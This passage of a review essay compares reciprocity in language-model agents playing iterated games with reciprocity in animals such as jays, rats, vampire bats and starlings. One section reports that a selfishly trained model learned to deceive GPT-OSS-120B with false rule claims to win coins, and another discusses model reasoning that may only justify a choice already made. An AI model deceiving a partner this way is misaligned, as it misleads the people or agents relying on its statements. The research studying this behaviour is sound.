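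More capable models may do better. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated in every round of a similar game in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, although each model played only once per condition. The models without extended reasoning in the same study made mistakes. A subtler test multiplies every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) applies this test to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese.

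Even the order of the options can affect cooperation. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Such changes, which add no information, shifted behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons across several games, compared with 56 of 111 for changes in what the models were told or how they were asked to think.

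Some of the second group are less troubling. A prompt that gives a model a self-interested personality should make it defect more, and it eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives "Defecting is a great strategy in this game" as an example of a prompt that would obviously bias the results. But asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step, which many researchers would regard as neutral, lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

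These drops may exaggerate how much each model's response rule changed. Both players in Bin Tareaf's games ran on the same model, so if a new prompt makes one copy defect early and the other retaliates, cooperation can collapse for the rest of the game. Using partners with fixed strategies removes this feedback. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 play 30 ten-round games per condition against each of four fixed strategies. Two of these are unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, so an experimenter could calculate partner contrast separately for each version of the prompt.

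### When the model knows which round is last

Affonso told the models the number of rounds in the prompt, and they reacted very differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 56.9 per cent of last rounds. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

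Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fits the strategic reciprocity of Weis and colleagues' agents, which cooperate only while doing so can influence the partner. Affonso suggests that Claude may instead value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that Claude may just not apply the reasoning about the last round. The drop from nearly 100 to 57 per cent does not isolate the effect of the game ending, because some of the fixed partners defect, and a reciprocal model would stop cooperating with them anyway. The rate of last-round cooperation with partners that had always cooperated would be a better measure.

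The evidence conflicts on whether models generally respond to a game's expected length. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that their models played differently when matches were likely to end sooner. In contrast, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that models mostly played tit-for-tat or cooperated unconditionally, and hardly responded to the chance of another round or to the reward for mutual cooperation. Differences between models and prompts could explain the disagreement.

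### The reasons models give

Language models can explain their moves more freely than any agent in the earlier sections. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 explanations and found that the models often discussed how long the match might last and what strategy the opponent was using. The researchers conclude that this reasoning helps determine the moves. The models wrote their reasons before choosing, so the text could have influenced the choice, but it may not accurately describe why they made it.

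In one of their examples, a Gemini model gave a reasonable-sounding explanation for defecting but missed why its opponent had defected. It was playing against generous tit-for-tat in a tournament where each round had a 25 per cent chance of being the last. In round four, it noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, predicted another defection and defected. But generous tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and defects only after its opponent defects, so the two defections must have been responses to Gemini's own defections in rounds one and two. Gemini treated this retaliation as hostility even though the full record was in its prompt.

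Affonso also found that the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation up to round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. The words match the moves, but the reasoning may not have caused the moves, since both could have the same cause. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimates, after each sentence of the model's reasoning, how strongly the model takes its opponent to be an unconditional cooperator and how likely the model is to defect. If the estimated likelihood of defection settles before the model has discussed its opponent, the discussion is probably a justification for a choice already made. An experimenter could also edit the reasoning and see whether the move changes.

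More reasoning doesn't reliably produce more cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models from OpenAI and Google cooperated less than the companies' other models. GPT-4o also became less cooperative over time in groups that included the reasoning model o1. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models in games where players contribute to a shared fund. However, Affonso (2026) found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its reasoning ability did.

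### What selfish fine-tuning does

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models still cooperate after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, rewarding each player only for its own score. The algorithm compared each game with others that had the same random setup and made the choices from higher-scoring games more likely.

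Each of the three games lasted ten rounds. The first was the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Both know what each item is worth to each player.

In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Both send a message, then say how many coins they want. If they tell the truth about their hands and the winner takes every coin, the winner earns 100 and the other player nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each and average 27.5.

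Habits from pretraining gave the models a better starting point than random weights, but selfish training still led to greedy play in every model family and every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' rewards started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to reveal their hands honestly and then ask for all the coins.

The result may not hold for every model, because Piche and colleagues did not measure how strongly their models reciprocated before training. A partner that responded like Claude Opus 4.6 would reward cooperation from the start. Whether two such models would keep cooperating under selfish training is unknown.

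### Rewarding moral choices

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi changed the reward instead. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the reward as

reward = payoff from the game + α × moral judgement of the action

where α sets the weight of the moral part. One of their moral rewards penalises a player for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. With the payoffs above, defecting gains a player at most 2 in the current round. A penalty of 3 would therefore make a short-sighted learner cooperate after its partner cooperates. After the partner defects, no penalty applies and defecting still pays more. The combined reward produces tit-for-tat from the second round on, although the moral part never tells the agent to punish anyone. Because the designer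 specified which partners deserve loyalty, this is closer to engineered reciprocity.

Tennant and colleagues also used the total payoff of both players as a reward. Cooperating raises this total whatever the partner does, from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects. An agent that maximised the total would therefore always cooperate and be easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes this risk in moral training more generally. Tennant and colleagues reported that some of the moral strategies carried over to other matrix games, and that moral training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier.

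### Training for reciprocity with Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' remedy was Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning update to favour helping the partner after things have gone well for the agent and harming the partner after they have gone badly. They used it to train Qwen-2.5-7B, which played half its games against earlier versions of itself. The table gives average rewards per round in the two splitting games. The cooperators and defectors are hand-written in Split No-Comm, but in Trust-and-Split they are trained models, with cooperators maximising the total reward and defectors their own.

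| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents passed the test that Lerer and Peysakhovich designed for amTFT. A partner earned more by cooperating with them than by defecting, by 16.2 in Split No-Comm and 7.1 in Trust-and-Split. With an unconditional cooperator, a partner earned slightly more by defecting than by cooperating (141.7 compared with about 128 in Split No-Comm, and 50.6 compared with 49.9 in Trust-and-Split).

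The averages include some failed training runs. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight runs ended with the rewards of permanent defection, and one Prisoner's Dilemma run was unstable. These failures may explain why the Trust-and-Split agents seem to take advantage of cooperators. If the two failed agents treated cooperators as the trained defectors did, the other six earned about 43 each and their partners earned about 44. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation still shows a clear advantage for the agents, so the successful ones probably did exploit cooperators to some extent.

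Piche and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run of all three games, even though the model still played against its earlier versions. Without the earlier versions as opponents, the agents became greedy only in Split No-Comm.

The method hasn't yet transferred easily to another model. When Olmo 3 7B was trained on Trust-and-Split with the settings used for Qwen, its output became malformed in all three runs. A separate agent was also trained for each game, so the results don't show whether a model that learns to reciprocate in the Prisoner's Dilemma would do so when dividing coins.

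Prompting offers some indirect evidence on that question. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model behaved much like a tit-for-tat player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not cooperate robustly in the other two games, where cooperation took several steps.

### Comparing trained and untrained reciprocity

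In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between trained and untrained models can be small. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with an unconditional cooperator and lost to a permanent defector only in the first round, so their partner contrast was close to tit-for-tat's nine in ten, at least in the successful runs. At the rates in Affonso's table, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a contrast of about eight in ten without training in the game, Gemini 3.1 Pro between five and six in ten, and GPT-5 Nano about zero.

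GPT-OSS-120B and the Advantage Alignment agents differed far more in how well they resisted an exploiter trained to beat them. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, said it therefore valued the coins more, and persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to ask for fewer. When they trained the same kind of exploiter against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the exploiter learned to cooperate.

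GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, also fell for false claims about the rules, in a single run at low reasoning effort. Refusing to cooperate protected it in those games, but in a game with messages it could still lose by believing a false statement. A language model may therefore need to check what its partner says as well as respond to what its partner does. The comparison with Advantage Alignment isn't entirely fair to the larger models, because the trained agents had practised this game and the others had not.

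It is less clear whether trained reciprocity is also more robust to changes in wording. Piche and colleagues found that their models could be sensitive to the required answer format, so they chose one that worked and used it throughout. A trained agent may have learned to respond to its partner's conduct or to that particular text format. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* examines a related problem by giving morally trained models personas meant to turn them against their training. A simpler first test for Advantage Alignment agents would be to reverse the order of A and B, since that kind of change removed most of Qwen3-14B's cooperation.

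## What does reciprocity demand of an animal, and how common is it?

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism to explain why an animal might help another that isn't a relative. The donor loses something by helping, but gains overall if the recipient later returns the favour. Trivers set three conditions: the help must benefit the recipient much more than it harms the donor, the two must have repeated chances to help each other, and they must be able to detect cheats.

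Biologists once thought that many species met these conditions. Most reviews now conclude that reciprocity is rare or absent outside humans, although a substantial minority of researchers disagree. Researchers dispute both what animals do and how to define reciprocity.

### Waiting, counting and remembering

Stevens and Hauser (2004) argue in *Why be nice?* that Trivers's conditions are harder to meet than they look. A reciprocating animal may have to remember how each partner behaved, judge whether a return was fair, resist the temptation to cheat, and wait for its reward.

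Waiting may be the hardest. Psychologists often describe the present value of a delayed reward as

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Stevens and Hauser cite estimates of 0.67 per second for pigeons, 0.17 per second for rats and 0.014 per month for people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner gives up 2 now for 4 later. By this formula, the exchange stops being worthwhile when the delay exceeds 1/k, which is about 1.5 seconds for a pigeon, 6 seconds for a rat and 6 years for a person. The pigeons and rats were waiting for food and the people for money, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, but even a much more patient rat would struggle to wait until tomorrow.

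Animals also count imprecisely. A rat that must press a key 4 times for food usually gets it right, but if the target is 24, it often presses anywhere from 20 to 30 times. An animal that can't tell a full return from a partial one can be exploited. But Stevens and Hauser accept that this matters only when exchanges have to be exact.

Their case about memory is weaker because few studies had tested it in animals. They cite an experiment in which people played a memory game between rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. These players used a generous form of tit-for-tat, while players without the distraction used something closer to win-stay, lose-shift. Overall outcomes were the same, which suggests that taxing a player's memory may change the rule they follow without ending cooperation.

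### Impatient blue jays

Stevens and Stephens (2004) describe a 1995 experiment in which blue jays did not cooperate in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, though they readily cooperated in a game with no temptation to cheat. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tested whether impatience was the reason. They split 16 jays into eight pairs, and one bird in each pair chose freely between a perch for cooperating and a perch for defecting. The other was a stooge trained to hop to whichever perch had a light above it, so a computer could make it play tit-for-tat or always defect.

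Each payoff was the one from the first section plus 2 food pellets, so mutual cooperation gave the free bird 4 pellets and mutual defection gave it 2. Plays came in quick groups of four, with nearly six minutes between groups. In some treatments, the food fell into a transparent box that opened only after the fourth play. A bird that kept cooperating with a tit-for-tat stooge then received 16 pellets at once, and one that kept defecting received 8. In the other treatments, the bird could eat after every play, so it could get the gain from a defection immediately.

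Stephens and colleagues first used easier payoffs to get each bird cooperating at least 80 per cent of the time, then switched to the dilemma for about 1,000 choices. Cooperation remained high only when the stooge played tit-for-tat and the food accumulated. It fell towards zero when the stooge always defected. When the stooge played tit-for-tat but the food came immediately, three of the eight birds kept cooperating and five drifted towards defection. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that an animal needs both a responsive partner and a reason to consider rewards beyond the next one.

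The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the jays themselves reciprocated. The table shows how often they cooperated after each outcome with the tit-for-tat stooge.

| Previous play | Food accumulated | Food came at once | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.76 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Only the stooge defected | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only the jay defected | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1 |
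| Both defected | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0 |

With accumulated food, a defection by the stooge lowered the jay's probability of cooperating by only 0.17 to 0.25, depending on the jay's own last move. A selfish partner would do better by defecting against such a bird. Even this small drop may reflect a tendency of the jay to repeat its own moves rather than a response to the stooge, because the stooge always copied the jay's move from the previous play.

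Like learning agents that train only against tit-for-tat, the jays had no reason to retaliate. To test whether jays can learn to reciprocate, an experimenter would have to pair the same bird with some stooges worth cooperating with and others worth punishing.

Other tests with animals have also produced little or no cooperation. Bautista and Martín found none in coal tits, even in a milder version of the dilemma. Stevens and Hauser describe an experiment in which cotton-top tamarins, a species of small monkey, could pull a tool that gave food only to their partner. The tamarins pulled much more often for partners that always pulled for them than for partners that never did. But they pulled less than half the time overall, and they gave less food as the games went on.

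### Rats that pass help on

Rats have given more positive results, perhaps because the experiments tested a simpler form of reciprocity. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) tested whether a rat that has received help becomes more helpful to a stranger. This behaviour, called generalised reciprocity, requires an animal to remember only how others have recently treated it, not who did what.

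A rat could pull a stick to bring an oat flake within its neighbour's reach, but got nothing itself. For five days, each of 19 female rats received food this way from three unfamiliar partners. In the comparison treatment, three other unfamiliar partners did not pull, and the experimenter gave her the same amount of food after each session. On the sixth day of each treatment, she could pull for a new partner. The rats pulled a median of 0.86 times a minute after receiving help and 0.71 times after receiving no help, a 21 per cent difference. Alone in the cage, they pulled only 0.29 times a minute, so they were not pulling just out of habit.

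In a follow-up study, a rat was about 51 per cent more likely to help a partner that had helped her before than to help a stranger after receiving help from others. Rats therefore seem to use information about a particular partner when they have it, and otherwise rely on their general experience.

Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, made the task harder by having each rat meet four partners on four consecutive days, some helpful and some not. On the fifth day, the rat could give food to one of them, and the amount of help it gave closely matched what that partner had given. This is good evidence that rats can remember several partners, though four partners over four days is still a modest amount to remember.

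The main weakness of the 2007 experiment is the training. For eight weeks, each rat had taken turns with a littermate, 35 sessions as donor and 35 as receiver, and the gap between turns had gradually grown to two days. Rutte and Taborsky argue convincingly that the rats did not learn to return help during the experiment itself, because they could not pull on the days when they received food. But the rats may already have learned in training that giving and receiving go together.

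*Experimental evidence for reciprocity in allogrooming among wild-type Norway rats* avoids this problem by studying grooming. Researchers put salt water on a part of a rat's body that it could not easily clean, which led its partner to groom it. Rats that had received more grooming gave more in return, without training. They also groomed dominant partners more than subordinate ones, so repayment was not the only influence.

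The two forms of reciprocity do not always occur together. According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a 2020 review, female rats of wild descent pass help on to strangers but males do not. *Working dogs cooperate among one another by generalised reciprocity* reports the opposite pattern in dogs, which pulled more for others after receiving help, but no more for the dog that had helped them than for a stranger. An observer who saw only two dogs helping each other could easily have assumed that they remembered each other's favours.

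### Vampire bats and their donors

Carter and Wilkinson (2013) point out in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that most controlled experiments on reciprocity involve acts that require very little sacrifice from the animal or that it has to learn for the experiment. Researchers can instead study food sharing in common vampire bats, which do it naturally. The bats feed only on blood and die after about 70 hours without it, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate part of its meal for one that has not.

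Wilkinson reported in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984) that sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the recipient's opportunity to repay. Mothers feeding their own offspring accounted for 77 of the 110 donations he saw. He also tested unrelated bats in captivity, where recipients returned a donation on four of six possible occasions. That was more often than chance would predict, but six occasions is a very small sample for what became a textbook example.

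Critics proposed other explanations. The bats might have mistaken strangers for kin, helped everyone in the group indiscriminately or given in to persistent begging. Carter and Wilkinson, in *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013), tested these explanations with a captive colony whose members had lived together for more than two years. On each of 52 trial days, they returned a bat to the group after a 24-hour fast and filmed it for two hours. They fasted 20 different bats in all, and group members fed the hungry bat on 48 of the 52 days.

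Of the 98 pairings in which one bat fed another, 64 per cent were between unrelated bats, compared with about 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship. The amount of food a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner. Begging seems an unlikely explanation, because outside mother–offspring pairs the donor started 62 per cent of the feeding bouts, and older or larger bats received no more than others.

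These results show that food tends to go both ways within a pair, but they are much weaker evidence that one meal leads to the next. When Carter and Wilkinson followed donations in chronological order, the amount a bat had received from a partner did not significantly predict the amount it later gave. The share of the partner's food that each bat provided was a significant predictor, but it explained only 8 per cent of the variation.

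For his thesis, *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, Carter (2015) tried to disrupt food sharing between seven pairs of females that had fed each other in the past. Four of the pairs were mothers and their adult daughters. For a time he prevented each pair from sharing, so that each bat could receive food only from others. A bat playing tit-for-tat should then have stopped feeding its partner, but the relationships seemed unaffected. Bats may still respond to a partner's behavior over longer periods, or exchange grooming as well as food. The experiment rules out strict tit-for-tat in these pairs, but it doesn't show whether a persistent cheat would eventually lose its donors.

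Reciprocity is easier to see in new relationships, because the partners have no shared history that would lead them to overlook a failure to reciprocate. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) introduced unfamiliar females to each other. Few pairs shared food, but those that did had usually groomed each other at an increasing rate beforehand. The bats seemed to test a partner with grooming, which risks little, before giving up food.

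Feeding unrelated bats may also be a form of insurance. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* proposes that a female with relatives in the roost still gains by helping others, because she then has more potential donors. In Carter's thesis, females that had fed more unrelated bats had more donors, and females with more donors received more food when they went hungry. On this view, a bat benefits from having more donors even if none of them returns exactly as much food as it received.

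### What should count as reciprocity?

Biologists who doubt that reciprocity is common usually favour simpler explanations for helping. An animal that helps a relative promotes copies of its own genes. Two animals may each act in their own interest and happen to benefit each other. In pseudo-reciprocity, an animal helps a partner because the partner's self-interested behaviour will then benefit the helper, as when a larger group makes everyone safer. Animals can also force others to help by harassing or punishing them. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, describes the issue as unsettled but reports an increasing tendency to consider these alternatives.

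In an influential 2009 critique, Tim Clutton-Brock also objected that nobody had shown that help caused the donor a net loss of fitness at the time it was given. Carter replies in *The Reciprocity Controversy* (2014) that this is nearly impossible to show, because critics have not accepted lost energy or a greater risk of death as sufficient evidence. Clutton-Brock's demand is partly reasonable, because help that involves no loss needs no repayment to explain it. But few explanations of animal behaviour could meet this standard.

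Carter argues more broadly that reciprocity seems rare because researchers have narrowed its meaning. They look for tit-for-tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with an immediate response to a single partner, and often assume that the animal must plan ahead and keep score. Trivers's original idea was wider and included leaving a cheat for a better partner. Carter therefore defines reciprocity as help that depends on the help received in return, whatever mechanism produces it. By that definition, even plants reciprocate, since some cut off resources to root bacteria that supply too little nitrogen.

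Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, likewise object to reserving the term for animals that calculate costs and benefits. An animal could instead reciprocate through its attitude to a partner. If grooming, food and support in fights all make it like the partner more, it doesn't have to compare their values or remember each occasion. Carter's experiments with oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, offer some evidence for this. Bats that inhaled it gave slightly larger meals and groomed more, but did not help more partners.

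Attitudes could also explain why animals with close bonds tolerate a temporary imbalance, as human friends do. But an attitude that forgives almost anything would be hard to distinguish from unconditional helping. To count as reciprocity even under the broad definition, an attitude has to change when the partner's behaviour does. Carter describes an experiment on wild vervet monkeys that found such a change. Researchers gave a low-ranking female the ability to open a store of food for her group, and others soon groomed her much more relative to how much she groomed them. When a second female gained the same ability, the first one's advantage fell by about half.

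The strongest field evidence comes from pied flycatchers, small birds that gather to drive owls away from their nests. Krams and colleagues studied groups of three neighbouring pairs, A, B and C. They showed A an owl while holding B captive, so only C could help. When B and C later faced owls at the same time, A went to C's nest in 30 of 32 trials.

*Game theory in biology* points out that birds joining a mob face less risk than those that start it, and may benefit from driving the predator out of the area. This could explain why a pair helps, but not why it prefers the neighbour that helped before. Later experiments by the same group strengthen the evidence for that preference. When the nests were only 20 to 24 metres apart, the birds helped whether or not their neighbours had helped them, presumably because a nearby owl threatened them too. At greater distances, they helped only neighbours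 that had helped them.

They also seemed to excuse a neighbour for not helping if it had been absent. A joined B on 20 of 21 later occasions if B had been completely absent, but on only 2 of 20 if recordings of B's calls had made it sound as though B was present and refused to help. The flycatchers meet a much stricter standard than Carter's definition, since their help depends on a particular neighbour's past behaviour and on what they give up by helping.

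### Twenty years of starlings

Most studies are too short to detect favours that animals return years later. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) followed nine groups of superb starlings in Kenya for 40 breeding seasons over 20 years. In each group, several pairs breed while other birds help to feed the chicks and defend the nests. Nearly three quarters of the starlings with complete life histories switched between breeding and helping more than once, so breeders could later repay their helpers. Biologists had generally assumed that this could not happen in such species, because a bird that starts breeding seldom goes back to helping.

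Earl and colleagues could have observed help in both directions in 528 pairs, and saw it in 142. On average, 272 days separated help given from help received. After allowing for kinship, starlings helped at about 2.7 times the rate when one of the breeders was a reciprocating partner. The total amount of help a bird received from its group did not explain the pattern, which counts against generalised reciprocity. Kinship did not explain it either, although the starlings also favoured relatives. The effect was clear in birds that had joined from other groups. Females that stayed in the group where they hatched never bred there, so other birds could not repay them by helping them breed.

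The analysis counted a pair as reciprocal if help went both ways at any time during the study. It therefore gives stronger evidence of lasting two-way relationships than of earlier favours causing later ones. Earl and colleagues acknowledge that pseudo-reciprocity is hard to exclude, because a bird may benefit just from keeping a partner alive.

Their data also suggest why reciprocity may have seemed rarer than it is. Favouritism towards relatives was detectable after three breeding seasons, but detecting reciprocal helping took at least 27, or more than 13 years of fieldwork. A short study's failure to find reciprocity is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Few species have records long enough to test for it, so these data do not show that reciprocity is common.

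Playing recorded calls could help to establish cause and effect. Researchers played calls that made particular dwarf mongooses seem to have spent more time on guard, and the rest of the group groomed those animals more later that day. A similar experiment with starlings would have to make a partner seem helpful, then wait until a later season to see whether that partner received more help.

### Inherited rule, learning or calculation?

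The same conditional help could come from a rule that natural selection built in, from learning which partners bring rewards, or from working out the consequences of each choice. These explanations predict different behavior in animals whose experience an experimenter controls.

| Mechanism | An animal that nobody has ever repaid | When returning favours stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited rule | Returns favours if it meets the right natural cues | Continues to return them |
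| Associative learning | Does not yet return favours | Gradually stops |
| Flexible calculation | Returns favours once it understands the consequences | Stops as soon as it learns of the change |

The blue jays look most like associative learners. Their cooperation changed over hundreds of plays, and they could not have inherited a rule about coloured lights and perches. Carter therefore considers such set-ups a poor test of what animals do in nature. A bird that caches food can remember thousands of hiding places for months, yet might do badly on a general memory test. Stevens and two co-authors conceded in 2005 that reciprocity might occur where natural selection has produced a specialised mechanism for it.

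It is harder to tell whether rats learn to reciprocate. They learned to pull the stick, but their grooming suggests that they tended to return favours before any experimenter trained them. They could have learned this from littermates early in life. To test this, an experimenter could raise young rats with companions that groomed them regardless of whether they groomed back, then see if the young rats still returned favours. In *The smell of hunger*, rats adjusted their help to a partner's need, apparently by smell, so a donor can direct food to the partner that benefits most without estimating anyone's gains.

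In the bats, both inheritance and learning probably play a part. The tendency to form bonds gradually through grooming may be inherited, while each bat learns from experience which partners to bond with. Carter's failed attempt to disrupt established bonds is evidence against rapid calculation, though it may only mean that the bats learned little from a short interruption about a partner they had known for years.

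The flycatchers seem the most calculating, since they take into account distance and whether a neighbour had an excuse for not helping. But owls and absent neighbours are ordinary parts of a flycatcher's life, so selection could have built those exceptions into an inherited rule. To show that they calculate, the birds would have to adjust correctly to a change their ancestors never faced, before experiencing its results.

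Cleaner fish eat dead skin off larger fish, known as clients. In a task that mimicked the payoffs they face on the reef, adult cleaners learned faster than young ones and several primate species. The advantage over primates suggests a specialised ability, and the difference between adults and young suggests that the ability depends on experience or maturity. Raising cleaners without clients and testing them as adults would separate the effects of experience and maturity.
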